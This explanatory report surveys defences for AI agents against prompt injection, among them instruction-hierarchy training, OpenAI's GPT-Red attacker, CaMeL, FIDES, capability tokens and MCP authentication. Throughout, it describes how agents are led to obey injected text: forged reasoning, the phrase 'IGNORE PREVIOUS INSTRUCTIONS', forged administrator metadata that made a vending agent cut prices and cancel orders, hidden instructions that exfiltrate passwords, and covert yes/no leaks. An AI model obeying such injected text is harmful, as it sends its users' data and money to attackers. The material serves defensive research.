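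OpenAI borrows source-and-sink analysis from software security to decide where controls belong. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending a message. An attack needs both, so a check at the sink can stop it even after the attacker has manipulated the model.

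Most attacks on ChatGPT are attempts to make it send information from the conversation to a third party. In most cases OpenAI knows of, the trained model refuses. When it doesn't, a check called Safe Url looks for private information in the outgoing request and, if it finds any, asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works for web addresses. OpenAI uses an index of public addresses, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it probably doesn't contain this user's secrets, and the agent can open it. Otherwise the system prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user. A list of trusted sites would not be enough, because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an attacker's site.

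The check covers only leaks through the address itself, and OpenAI says it does not make a page's content trustworthy. It also suits browsing better than discovering tools. A fare search has to include the traveller's own dates and destination, so a crawler will rarely have seen the same request before. Applying the check to every new tool would therefore interrupt the traveller during ordinary searches. Security then depends more on the model's judgement.

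### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers train this judgement largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. OpenAI rewards its models for following an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in the context. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) ranks system messages first, then the application's developer, then the user, and tool results last.

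The definition starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and takes the sources of instructions from highest rank to lowest. Cᵢ is the set of responses that the i-th source's instructions allow. If some of the remaining responses, Bᵢ₋₁, are in Cᵢ, the model keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none are, it ignores that source's instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model must ignore the user's request and keep the PIN secret.

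This settles conflicts, but many requests an open-ended agent receives don't conflict with anything. The traveller said nothing about deposits, so the hotel agent's demand for another $200 is compatible with her instructions as long as the total stays under $1,500. Taken literally, the definition lets her agent pay. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, tells agents to fill in such details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects, which again depends on judgement.

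Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between instructions, such as a developer's ban on a word and a user's message designed to elicit it. A short program could grade each answer, which avoided the errors of using a model as the judge. A second model, with no safety guardrails, wrote the hostile messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised them. This is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks aimed at its weaknesses. Some tasks penalised needless refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever a password appeared.

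After retraining, the model's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts, and usually offered a $510 bounty to be split among those who beat a given target. These attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. On OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The training tasks were mostly simple rules about words and formats, so these results are good evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of known attacks.

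Retraining slightly lowered the model's win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference from 0.46 to 0.40. The protection was also weaker against an adaptive attack. When Guo and colleagues froze the retrained model and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why the hierarchy is hard to instil. Text reaches a model with a label for its source, but measurements of models' internal activity indicate that they identify the source by how the text sounds. If a command on a web page sounds like the user, the model represents it much like the user's own words. Ye and colleagues also planted fake reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, in prompts and tool results. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time on leading models,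 against a baseline near zero.

A model's resistance to attack can also depend on the format in which hostile text arrives. *TRACER* (2026) found that, in small models, changing only the wrapper around untrusted text could substantially change how often an attack worked, and that training on several wrappers helped. A newly discovered tool may return results in a format absent from the model's training, so good scores on familiar tools may not predict resistance to attacks through new ones.

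### GPT-Red

Human testers cannot write enough attacks to train a large model. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack its other models. The training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

Each round begins with a defender model partway through an ordinary task, such as searching documents or fixing code. The training system picks a place where a stranger's text could enter, typically a tool result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text. It writes an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Once it submits a final version, automatic checks reject anything a real attacker couldn't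 have done, and the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task. Training then updates both models.

This self-play keeps the attacks difficult, because a trick stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote lines such as "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". Later it forged the defender's reasoning, including a made-up policy that required the harmful step. Ye and colleagues found the same kind of attack.

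OpenAI first tested GPT-Red as an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a public injection competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it used forged metadata to make its message to the real agent appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

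OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1, which had no training against GPT-Red or its precursors, resisted 5.2% of a set of fake-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, where the attack is in a message to the model rather than in a tool result, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked against GPT-5.6.

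GPT-Red made new indirect injection attacks, which arrive through tools and documents, on GPT-5.6 in the competition replica. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This figure counts attempts, so it isn't comparable to the 84% of scenarios for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the original competition.

For an open-ended agent, the most important results are those on material left out of training. Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. During training, the rate at which GPT-5.6 resisted these attacks rose to between just over 50% and 89%. The attacks were unusually strong, and grading errors made perfect scores impossible on some tests. Even so, the skill carried over only partly to unfamiliar situations.

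A model can look more secure by doing less. OpenAI checked for this and reports that ordinary abilities were unaffected, including on tasks designed to reveal needless refusals, but its announcement gives no figures. Figures would be useful because Guo and colleagues reported small losses.

GPT-Red's training also left out some of the attacks that discovery makes possible. GPT-Red could alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not how a tool worked or the format of its output. The dishonest provider of a fare tool controls both, along with the tool's description. OpenAI's results therefore mainly concern hostile text that arrives through an honest tool, and they don't measure resistance to tool poisoning or rug pulls. GPT-Red was also trained less on attacks that unfold over several exchanges, which a dishonest partner agent would use. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red,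 an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will keep testing for these attacks.

### Whether intelligence helps

GPT-Red's results are evidence that training helps, but the evidence that intelligence helps is weaker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden answers. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general ability. The paper predicts that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. But more capable models were also better attackers, so a smarter agent may be no safer if its attackers have smarter models too.

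A model's general ability is only weakly related to its resistance to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analysed the public competition that OpenAI later copied and found a correlation of −0.31 between ability and attack success across 13 models, which was not statistically significant. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) found a correlation of −0.28 across 19 models. More capable models did resist better within Anthropic's Claude family, but Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than ability. *CoDeL* (2026) conjectures that greater ability could help or hurt, because a larger model may notice a suspicious turn sooner but may also follow a plausible instruction more readily.

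*SusBench* (2025) tested agents and people on real sites with inserted dark patterns, which are designs that trick visitors into choices they didn't intend. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the best agent, which used GPT-5, avoided 68.3%. In this setting, agents in late 2025 were about as easy to manipulate as people. However, designers make dark patterns to fool people, and someone attacking an agent would choose tricks that work on models.

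### How far the comparison with staff holds

An employer knows who its workers are and can discipline or dismiss a careless one. Workers have also learned caution from different lives and jobs, though they can still be fooled, sometimes badly. In a case described in the drive-through essay on Schneier on Security, a caller posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees. But he had to win over each manager in a long phone call, and any of them might have hung up.

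Copies of one model do not differ in this way, and an attacker can practice on one copy before attacking the others, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. The attack won't work every time, because a model's output varies. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Models from different companies can share weaknesses too. In the competition, one template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But Wallace and colleagues found that many attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had tailored to one model failed on others.

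Proponents reply that a developer can also correct a flaw in every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff. In 2025 OpenAI's automated attacker found an email that made the Atlas agent send the user's resignation to her chief executive when she had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks this system had found and gave it to all Atlas users. OpenAI argues that it can stay ahead of outside attackers because it has a lot of computing power and can read its models' private reasoning.

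The fake-reasoning attack gives this reply mixed support. Ye and colleagues discovered it independently of OpenAI, and it was the most successful of 27 strategies in the competition, so OpenAI's automated search does find the kinds of attack that outsiders use. Later training also removed most of this weakness. But outsiders had found the attack while vulnerable models were in use. A correction also protects only the agents that run the corrected model. The hotel's agent may use an older model from another company, which the traveller cannot update.

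## The case for permission limits enforced outside the model

The traveller cannot update the hotel's model, but she can limit how much of her money and data it can reach. People who favour limits outside the model assume that some model in the system will eventually follow an attacker's instructions, so they use ordinary software to keep the damage small. If the payment system will release no more than $600 to the hotel's agent, that cap applies regardless of which model the agent runs or what a stranger has written to it.

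Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why a model is poorly suited to enforcing such a cap. Security engineers build on a trusted computing base, the components that an attacker cannot influence and that every other guarantee depends on. One example is a processor feature that stops data in certain regions of memory from running as a program, and does so the same way every time. By contrast, a model trained never to do something complies only with some probability. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

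### Least privilege and capability tokens

The main principles date from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs, and complete mediation, the rule that the system must check every access. In an agent, a runtime monitor can enforce both. The monitor is ordinary software that allows or denies each tool call according to rules, whatever the model writes.

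Least privilege is easier to apply to a phone app than to an agent. An app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task isn't known until the user types it. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. By then the context may contain text from strangers, so the model can no longer safely choose the new permissions. Clearing the context and starting again is secure, but the agent loses its work.

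The monitor also has to check actions at a level where rules make sense. Rules about mouse clicks aren't useful, because the same click can open a menu or transfer money. Christodorescu and colleagues cite ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce.

A capability is a narrow permission that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it, and nobody can forge one. Capabilities would have stopped Norm Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability to write to that file, and the user didn't have one.

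Mark Miller's 2006 thesis developed this approach under the name object capabilities. A program can use only the objects it has received references to, and it can pass on a weakened version of a reference but cannot make a stronger one. Similarly, a capability token for an agent is an unforgeable grant that permits one stated kind of action within stated limits, such as paying travel merchants up to $1,500. An ordinary login grants much broader access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

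### Treating the model's output as a proposal

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies these principles to agents that outsiders can extend, such as OpenClaw. In its example, a developer asks OpenClaw to summarise bug reports and update some documentation. Hidden text in one report instructs the agent to read the developer's cloud passwords, send them to an outsider and delete the project's history. Because the agent runs with all of the developer's permissions, the computer treats each step as an ordinary local action, and the logs show nothing unusual.

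In the design Chen and colleagues propose, the language model only suggests actions, and other software can then check each suggestion against a policy before it reaches a tool. They compare the agent to a partially trusted human delegate, and the goal is "to bound authority and recover when deviation occurs". OpenAI uses much the same comparison and also limits what its agents can do. But OpenAI hopes that the model will refuse most attacks and that the limits will rarely matter, while Chen and colleagues put the decisive controls in the surrounding software.

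The engineering is less mature than the principle. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found plenty of work on attacks and benchmarks, but little on how to withdraw a permission once an agent has it or how to run these controls day to day. Only two papers dealt with operations.

### The Rule of Two

The simplest of these limits takes a few minutes to explain to a developer. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent no more than two of them in one session:

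- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, usually human approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the third property to include destructive actions.

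One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private information, so Meta restricts its actions. A person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant can open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. The conference traveller could accept the confirmations. The second restriction would cause her more trouble, because every call to a newly found fare tool sends a stranger a request that her agent composed. Under a strict reading of the rule, she would have to approve each search.

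An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens a company's internal systems. This suits research followed by private analysis, but not a booking, which needs the outside connection at the end.

The rule is coarse because it limits the number of capabilities a session has without tracking which data goes where. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege, to be used until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It is a poor fit for some useful agents, such as those that work in the background.

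### Planning before reading

Finer controls keep text written by strangers from influencing which actions an agent takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one such control, called plan-then-execute, for some agents. In this design, the list of tool calls is fixed in advance. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, because software carries out the list as written. It can still alter the body of the email, since the calendar supplies that text.

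An agent booking the trip could follow a fixed plan of searching for fares, choosing the cheapest suitable one and paying. A poisoned fare result could not then make the agent search the mailbox for loyalty numbers, but it could still contain false prices that lead the agent to choose the attacker's ticket.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model makes the plan and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For example, when the quarantined model finds a hotel's email address on a web page, ordinary software stores the address under a name such as `hotel_email`. The privileged model can then give an instruction to message `hotel_email`, and the software fills in the real address when it sends the message. If the web page contained an injection, the stored value may be wrong,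 but the privileged model never reads it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops the dual-model pattern into a full system. The privileged model writes a program in the language Python before the agent reads any untrusted content. For the trip, a much simplified program might be:

```
fares  = fare_tool.search(origin, destination, dates)
choice = quarantined_model("Pick the cheapest refundable fare", fares)
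card.pay(choice.airline, choice.price)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from, including that `choice` depends on `fares` and that `fares` came from the tool's provider. Before each tool call, it checks the origins of the arguments against a policy. For example, a policy might forbid sending the fare tool anything derived from the traveller's passport scan. If the program contains branches, untrusted data can determine which one runs but cannot add a new one.

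*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Across five language models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent ran it separately. The tests switched off CaMeL's policies on data, so these figures measure only how well it keeps an attacker from changing the sequence of actions.

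The few attacks that still succeed matter to anyone whose agent delegates work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents running on GPT-5.2, all of which followed CaMeL's rules. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database where the attacker had hidden an instruction, and CaMeL treated the result as untrusted. A coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the hidden text and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

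The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the data keeps its record of origin. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the agents also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, which is awkward for an open-ended agent.

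### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. A text that mixes trusted and untrusted material is therefore untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

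Two main rules use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. The second allows data to go only to people on its list of readers. Developers can relax the first rule for some of an action's arguments. For example, they might require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but let its text include web search results.

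These rules would soon stop an ordinary agent from doing any work, because one untrusted email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, and a quarantined model can answer questions about them in a restricted form. The traveller's agent might ask whether the hotel's reply confirms three nights and allow only yes or no. The reply can still make that answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups FIDES with CaMeL because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

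Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without the rules, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the rules in force, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. FIDES's additional machinery mainly recovers some of the usefulness lost to the rules. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. FIDES did worst on travel, at 41%, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with the same rules doubled. Both models are now old, so these completion rates probably understate what FIDES could do today.

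Costa and colleagues got the perfect security score after marking a field as untrusted whenever some attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that the software enforces its labels, but not that a developer who doesn't know where attacks will come from would label everything correctly. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, an assumption that an open-ended agent cannot make.

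Labels also can't ensure that an action is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent looked at the amounts, which were labeled trusted, flagged a large one as suspicious and changed the password. It broke no rule because it never opened the untrusted descriptions, which would have explained the payment.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its injections after each failure. They found that limits on an agent's actions tended to hold up better than filters, although vague requests from users left agents much more exposed.

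The price is time and money. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) counted the tokens that agents used on 17 tasks on a desktop computer:

| Setup | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.8 million | 13,000 | not comparable |
| CaMeL | 3.0 million | 456,000 | $0.32 |
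| FIDES | 51.7 million | 1.9 million | $4.47 |

The defended agents had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase. Both systems were also designed for tools that return structured results, and an agent that works from a screen has few such tools.

Some leaks get past the labels. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that sends an outsider the number 1 or 0 depending on what the quarantined model concludes about an email. Neither number is private, so the check on CaMeL-style labels allows both. But an injection can make the quarantined model's conclusion depend on the user's private notes, so the outsider learns one fact from each message. Thirty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal a nine-digit passport number. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap, which Dongol has not yet analysed. Costa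 and colleagues deliberately left the same gap open in FIDES because they judged that closing it would block too much useful work.

### The fence theorem

Dongol proves a result about every attack within a stated model, whereas benchmarks can only show that particular attacks failed. The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but its language model never acts on instructions in untrusted content.

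Suppose the user's secret is either s₁ or s₂, and the attacker sends the agent the same content in both cases. If the attacker then sees different behaviour, the agent leaks the difference between s₁ and s₂. The real agent is *relatively secure* if the reference agent would also leak every difference that the real agent leaks, perhaps in response to a different message.

This definition allows disclosures the user wants. In one example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who writes "send your calendar" gets the calendar, but a meeting request would have worked too, so Dongol doesn't count the injection as a new leak. If the injection also extracts a password reset code, the agent fails the test, because no message would make the reference agent send the code.

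The fence theorem covers a monitor that removes certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. If the monitor removes every tool that an injection could call and never restores any, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. This is because any call that an injection triggers comes after the read, so the monitor blocks it and the attacker sees nothing. The planned steps then proceed as they would for the reference agent. Dongol checked the theorem and the example cases in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

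An agent has to lose its tool for sending messages before it reads an email, or at the same moment. If it reads the email and then a secret before losing the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret. Removing the tool between the email and the secret is still too late, because the agent may already have private data from earlier.

The theorem also depends on assumptions about the agent and its attacker:

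- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted content. Agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along are outside the theorem.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker cannot see refusals.
- Each injection triggers a single call, at a point that doesn't depend on the secret or on the monitor's earlier answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem can also miss leaks through the number of messages.
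- A tool's reply does not depend on what the agent sends it. This excludes a search engine run by the attacker, and it would exclude the traveller's fare tool.

Dongol also leaves out tool poisoning, multi-agent systems, and attacks that make an agent do something, such as buy the $900 watch, without leaking anything.

The fence prevents the agent from doing anything later that needs the removed tools. This doesn't affect an agent that summarises email and shows the result to its user, because the task never requires sending anything. In the trip example, a fence would remove the agent's access to the traveller's card and outgoing messages when the registry returned its first search results, before the agent had booked anything. The definition of relative security doesn't count this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tools. Even a monitor that refuses every call satisfies the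 definition.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

User approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted content, but how secure this is depends largely on what the user approves. Dongol compares two versions of an agent that reads an email, shows the user, Alice, a reply and sends it once she approves.

In the first version, Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one message. The email contains an instruction to send her private data, and the model follows it after she approves the reply but before the reply goes out. The monitor has recorded approval for one message, so it lets the data through. That uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted.

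In the second version, Alice approves the exact recipient and text. The model may still follow the injection, but the monitor blocks any message that differs from the one she approved. Dongol proves that only approved replies go out, and that all of them eventually do, as long as the injections only try to send messages and the model doesn't keep following them forever. A small leak remains. An attacker who can time the messages can tell when the private data is identical to the approved reply, because the injected copy then arrives one step early.

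For the trip, the weaker approval would be a button labelled "allow payment". The stronger one would name the airline, flight, date and price, such as $312, and the payment system would reject anything else. This guarantees that the payment matches what the screen showed, but the traveller may still approve it without reading it.

Budgets have a similar weakness, because they limit how much an agent can do in total but not who benefits from it. Dongol gives an agent permission to send one message, and an injection makes it send the reset code before it can send the planned reply. The agent is safe if it uses its whole budget before it reads anything untrusted, but that is rarely possible when it is comparing fares.

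### Narrowing authority at each handover

An agent that hires another agent should pass on less authority than it has. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a way for software to enforce this. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle and X the combinations of actions it may not take. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role has scope S₂, the software gives the new agent

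S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, along with every prohibition from either. Budgets can also only shrink, and whatever the agents above have already spent counts against each new agent's limit. Muruaga proves that the resources an attacker could reach therefore never increase from one handover to the next. Whether they decrease depends on how tightly someone restricts each role.

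The prohibited combinations cover actions that are harmless separately. An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga's second theorem shows that these prohibitions prevent every forbidden outcome, provided the list is complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded.

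Muruaga's security tests did not rely on the language model. On AgentDojo, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. The limits reduced the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for other manipulation. Most of the attacks that got through used the same type of action as the real task, such as creating a calendar event when the user had asked for a different one. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that needed only a single harmful action still worked, because the limits don't check the details of an allowed action.

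With the limits in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed 8.6 percentage points fewer legitimate tasks when a simulated person could approve the riskiest actions, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could. The checks took less than a millisecond. An attacker can get around the prohibited combinations by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, because the software starts a new record for each session.

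The conference traveller's agent has to read private dates and then send them to strangers, a combination that a sensible list of prohibitions would include. Muruaga's design lets a user lift a particular prohibition before a session begins, but an attacker who controls the agent can then use the same combination.

### Two tokens for the conference trip

Suppose the traveller gives her agent a capability token that allows payments of up to $1,500 in total, only to travel merchants, and expires after 48 hours. Her agent then makes a narrower token for the hotel's agent. This token allows payments of up to $600 in total, only to the hotel, expires after one hour, and cannot be passed on. The payment system checks both tokens, along with proof of which agent is presenting them.

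The $600 has to come out of the $1,500. If the payment system reserves it at the handover, the traveller's own agent has $900 left, and any part of the $600 that the hotel's agent hasn't spent returns to her agent when the hour is up. If the system instead treated the second token as a separate allowance, the two agents together could spend $2,100. The most she can lose in payments is therefore:

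| What the attacker controls | Shared budget | Separate budgets |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's agent only | $600 | $600 |
| The traveller's agent only, after the handover | $1,500, including whatever the hotel honestly charges | $1,500, plus whatever the hotel honestly charges |
| Both agents | $1,500 | $2,100 |

These are maximum losses, and the other limits make them less attractive to a thief. An attacker who controls only the hotel's agent can make the traveller pay for a suite she didn't want, but the money goes to the hotel. Under the shared budget, an attacker who controls the traveller's own agent can spend $900 at once, then wait an hour to spend whatever the hotel's agent hasn't. That attacker can also choose from more merchants, because "travel merchants" may include a small agency that the attacker runs. The limits hold however the attacker gained control, whether through the fare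 tool's description or a guest's message to the hotel.

The tokens don't prevent a bad purchase within the limits. Her agent can still spend $880 on a non-refundable flight for the wrong week, and if she misses the conference as a result, the harm may far exceed the price of the ticket. The ban on passing the token on stops the hotel's agent from giving a third party the right to spend her money, but the hotel's agent can still take orders from that third party and spend the money itself.

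Payment limits also do not protect her mailbox, calendar or passport scan. Those need separate tokens, such as one that lets the agent read only three days of her calendar, or only the emails from the conference organisers. These tokens reduce what her agent can reveal, but someone has to decide what each task and tool needs, which is much harder for a tool that nobody foresaw.

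## The case for identity, registries and accountability

Permissions limit what a stranger can take from the traveller, but they don't help her agent tell an honest fare tool from a crooked one. Shoppers can't inspect the code behind an unfamiliar website either, yet they buy from it because a certificate shows which domain they have reached and their bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. App stores also inspect software before anyone installs it. People who favour identity and accountability want similar institutions for agents. They accept that some tools will be dishonest and that attackers will fool some models, but they think strangers can still deal safely if others can check who they are and penalise them for cheating.

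Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that agents with different owners cannot count on a shared identity provider, authorisation policy, audit system or way to settle payments. Developers and researchers have proposed replacements for all of these, but each replacement proves something fairly narrow.

### Logging in to a tool

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation settles what they may do. MCP had rules for neither when it launched in November 2024. Its later rules build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar. The user logs in with an authorisation server, which gives the app an access token, a credential for stated permissions only. The app never handles her password. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces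 the main steps through the project's change logs:

| Version | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Developers had to make their own arrangements |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server each token is for | A malicious server could obtain tokens meant for another service |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a file at their own web address | Anonymous clients |
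| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer's name in a login response, if it contains one | A dishonest authorisation server could collect an honest one's login codes |

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) matters most for an agent that connects to unfamiliar servers. Under this revision, separate authorisation servers issue tokens instead of MCP servers, as Parecki (2025), a contributor to the specification, explained. The same revision also introduced the rule about naming a server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025).

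Suppose a thief runs the fare tool, and the traveller's calendar is on another MCP server. Without the rule, the thief's server could send her agent to log in at the calendar's authorisation server. The agent would get a calendar token and pass it to the fare tool, and the thief could use it to read her calendar. Under the rule, the agent has to request a token for the fare tool's address. The calendar server must reject any token issued for an address other than its own, so the thief can't use that token to read the calendar.

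Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. If the fare tool gets its prices from an airline's system, it must use a separate token for that system. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that the July changes apply long-standing OAuth practice to agents that deal with many servers and authorisation servers at once, and contain no fundamentally new ideas.

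These protections have gaps. Authorisation is still optional in MCP, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login services, reports that many implementations leave out both the server's name in the request and the check at the other end. The binding also covers only tokens. It stops the fare tool from opening the calendar itself, but the traveller's agent can still read the calendar and copy what it finds into the tool's "travel notes" field.

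Servers also need to know which program is calling them. MCP originally relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which any program could register itself and receive credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, calls this a critical flaw because the resulting clients have no link to a real developer or organisation. The November *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) therefore recommended that a client publish a description of itself at a secure web address, where the authorisation server can fetch it. A later *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) marks the older method for eventual removal, although it remains available for authorisation servers that don't support the new one.

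### Names and signed cards

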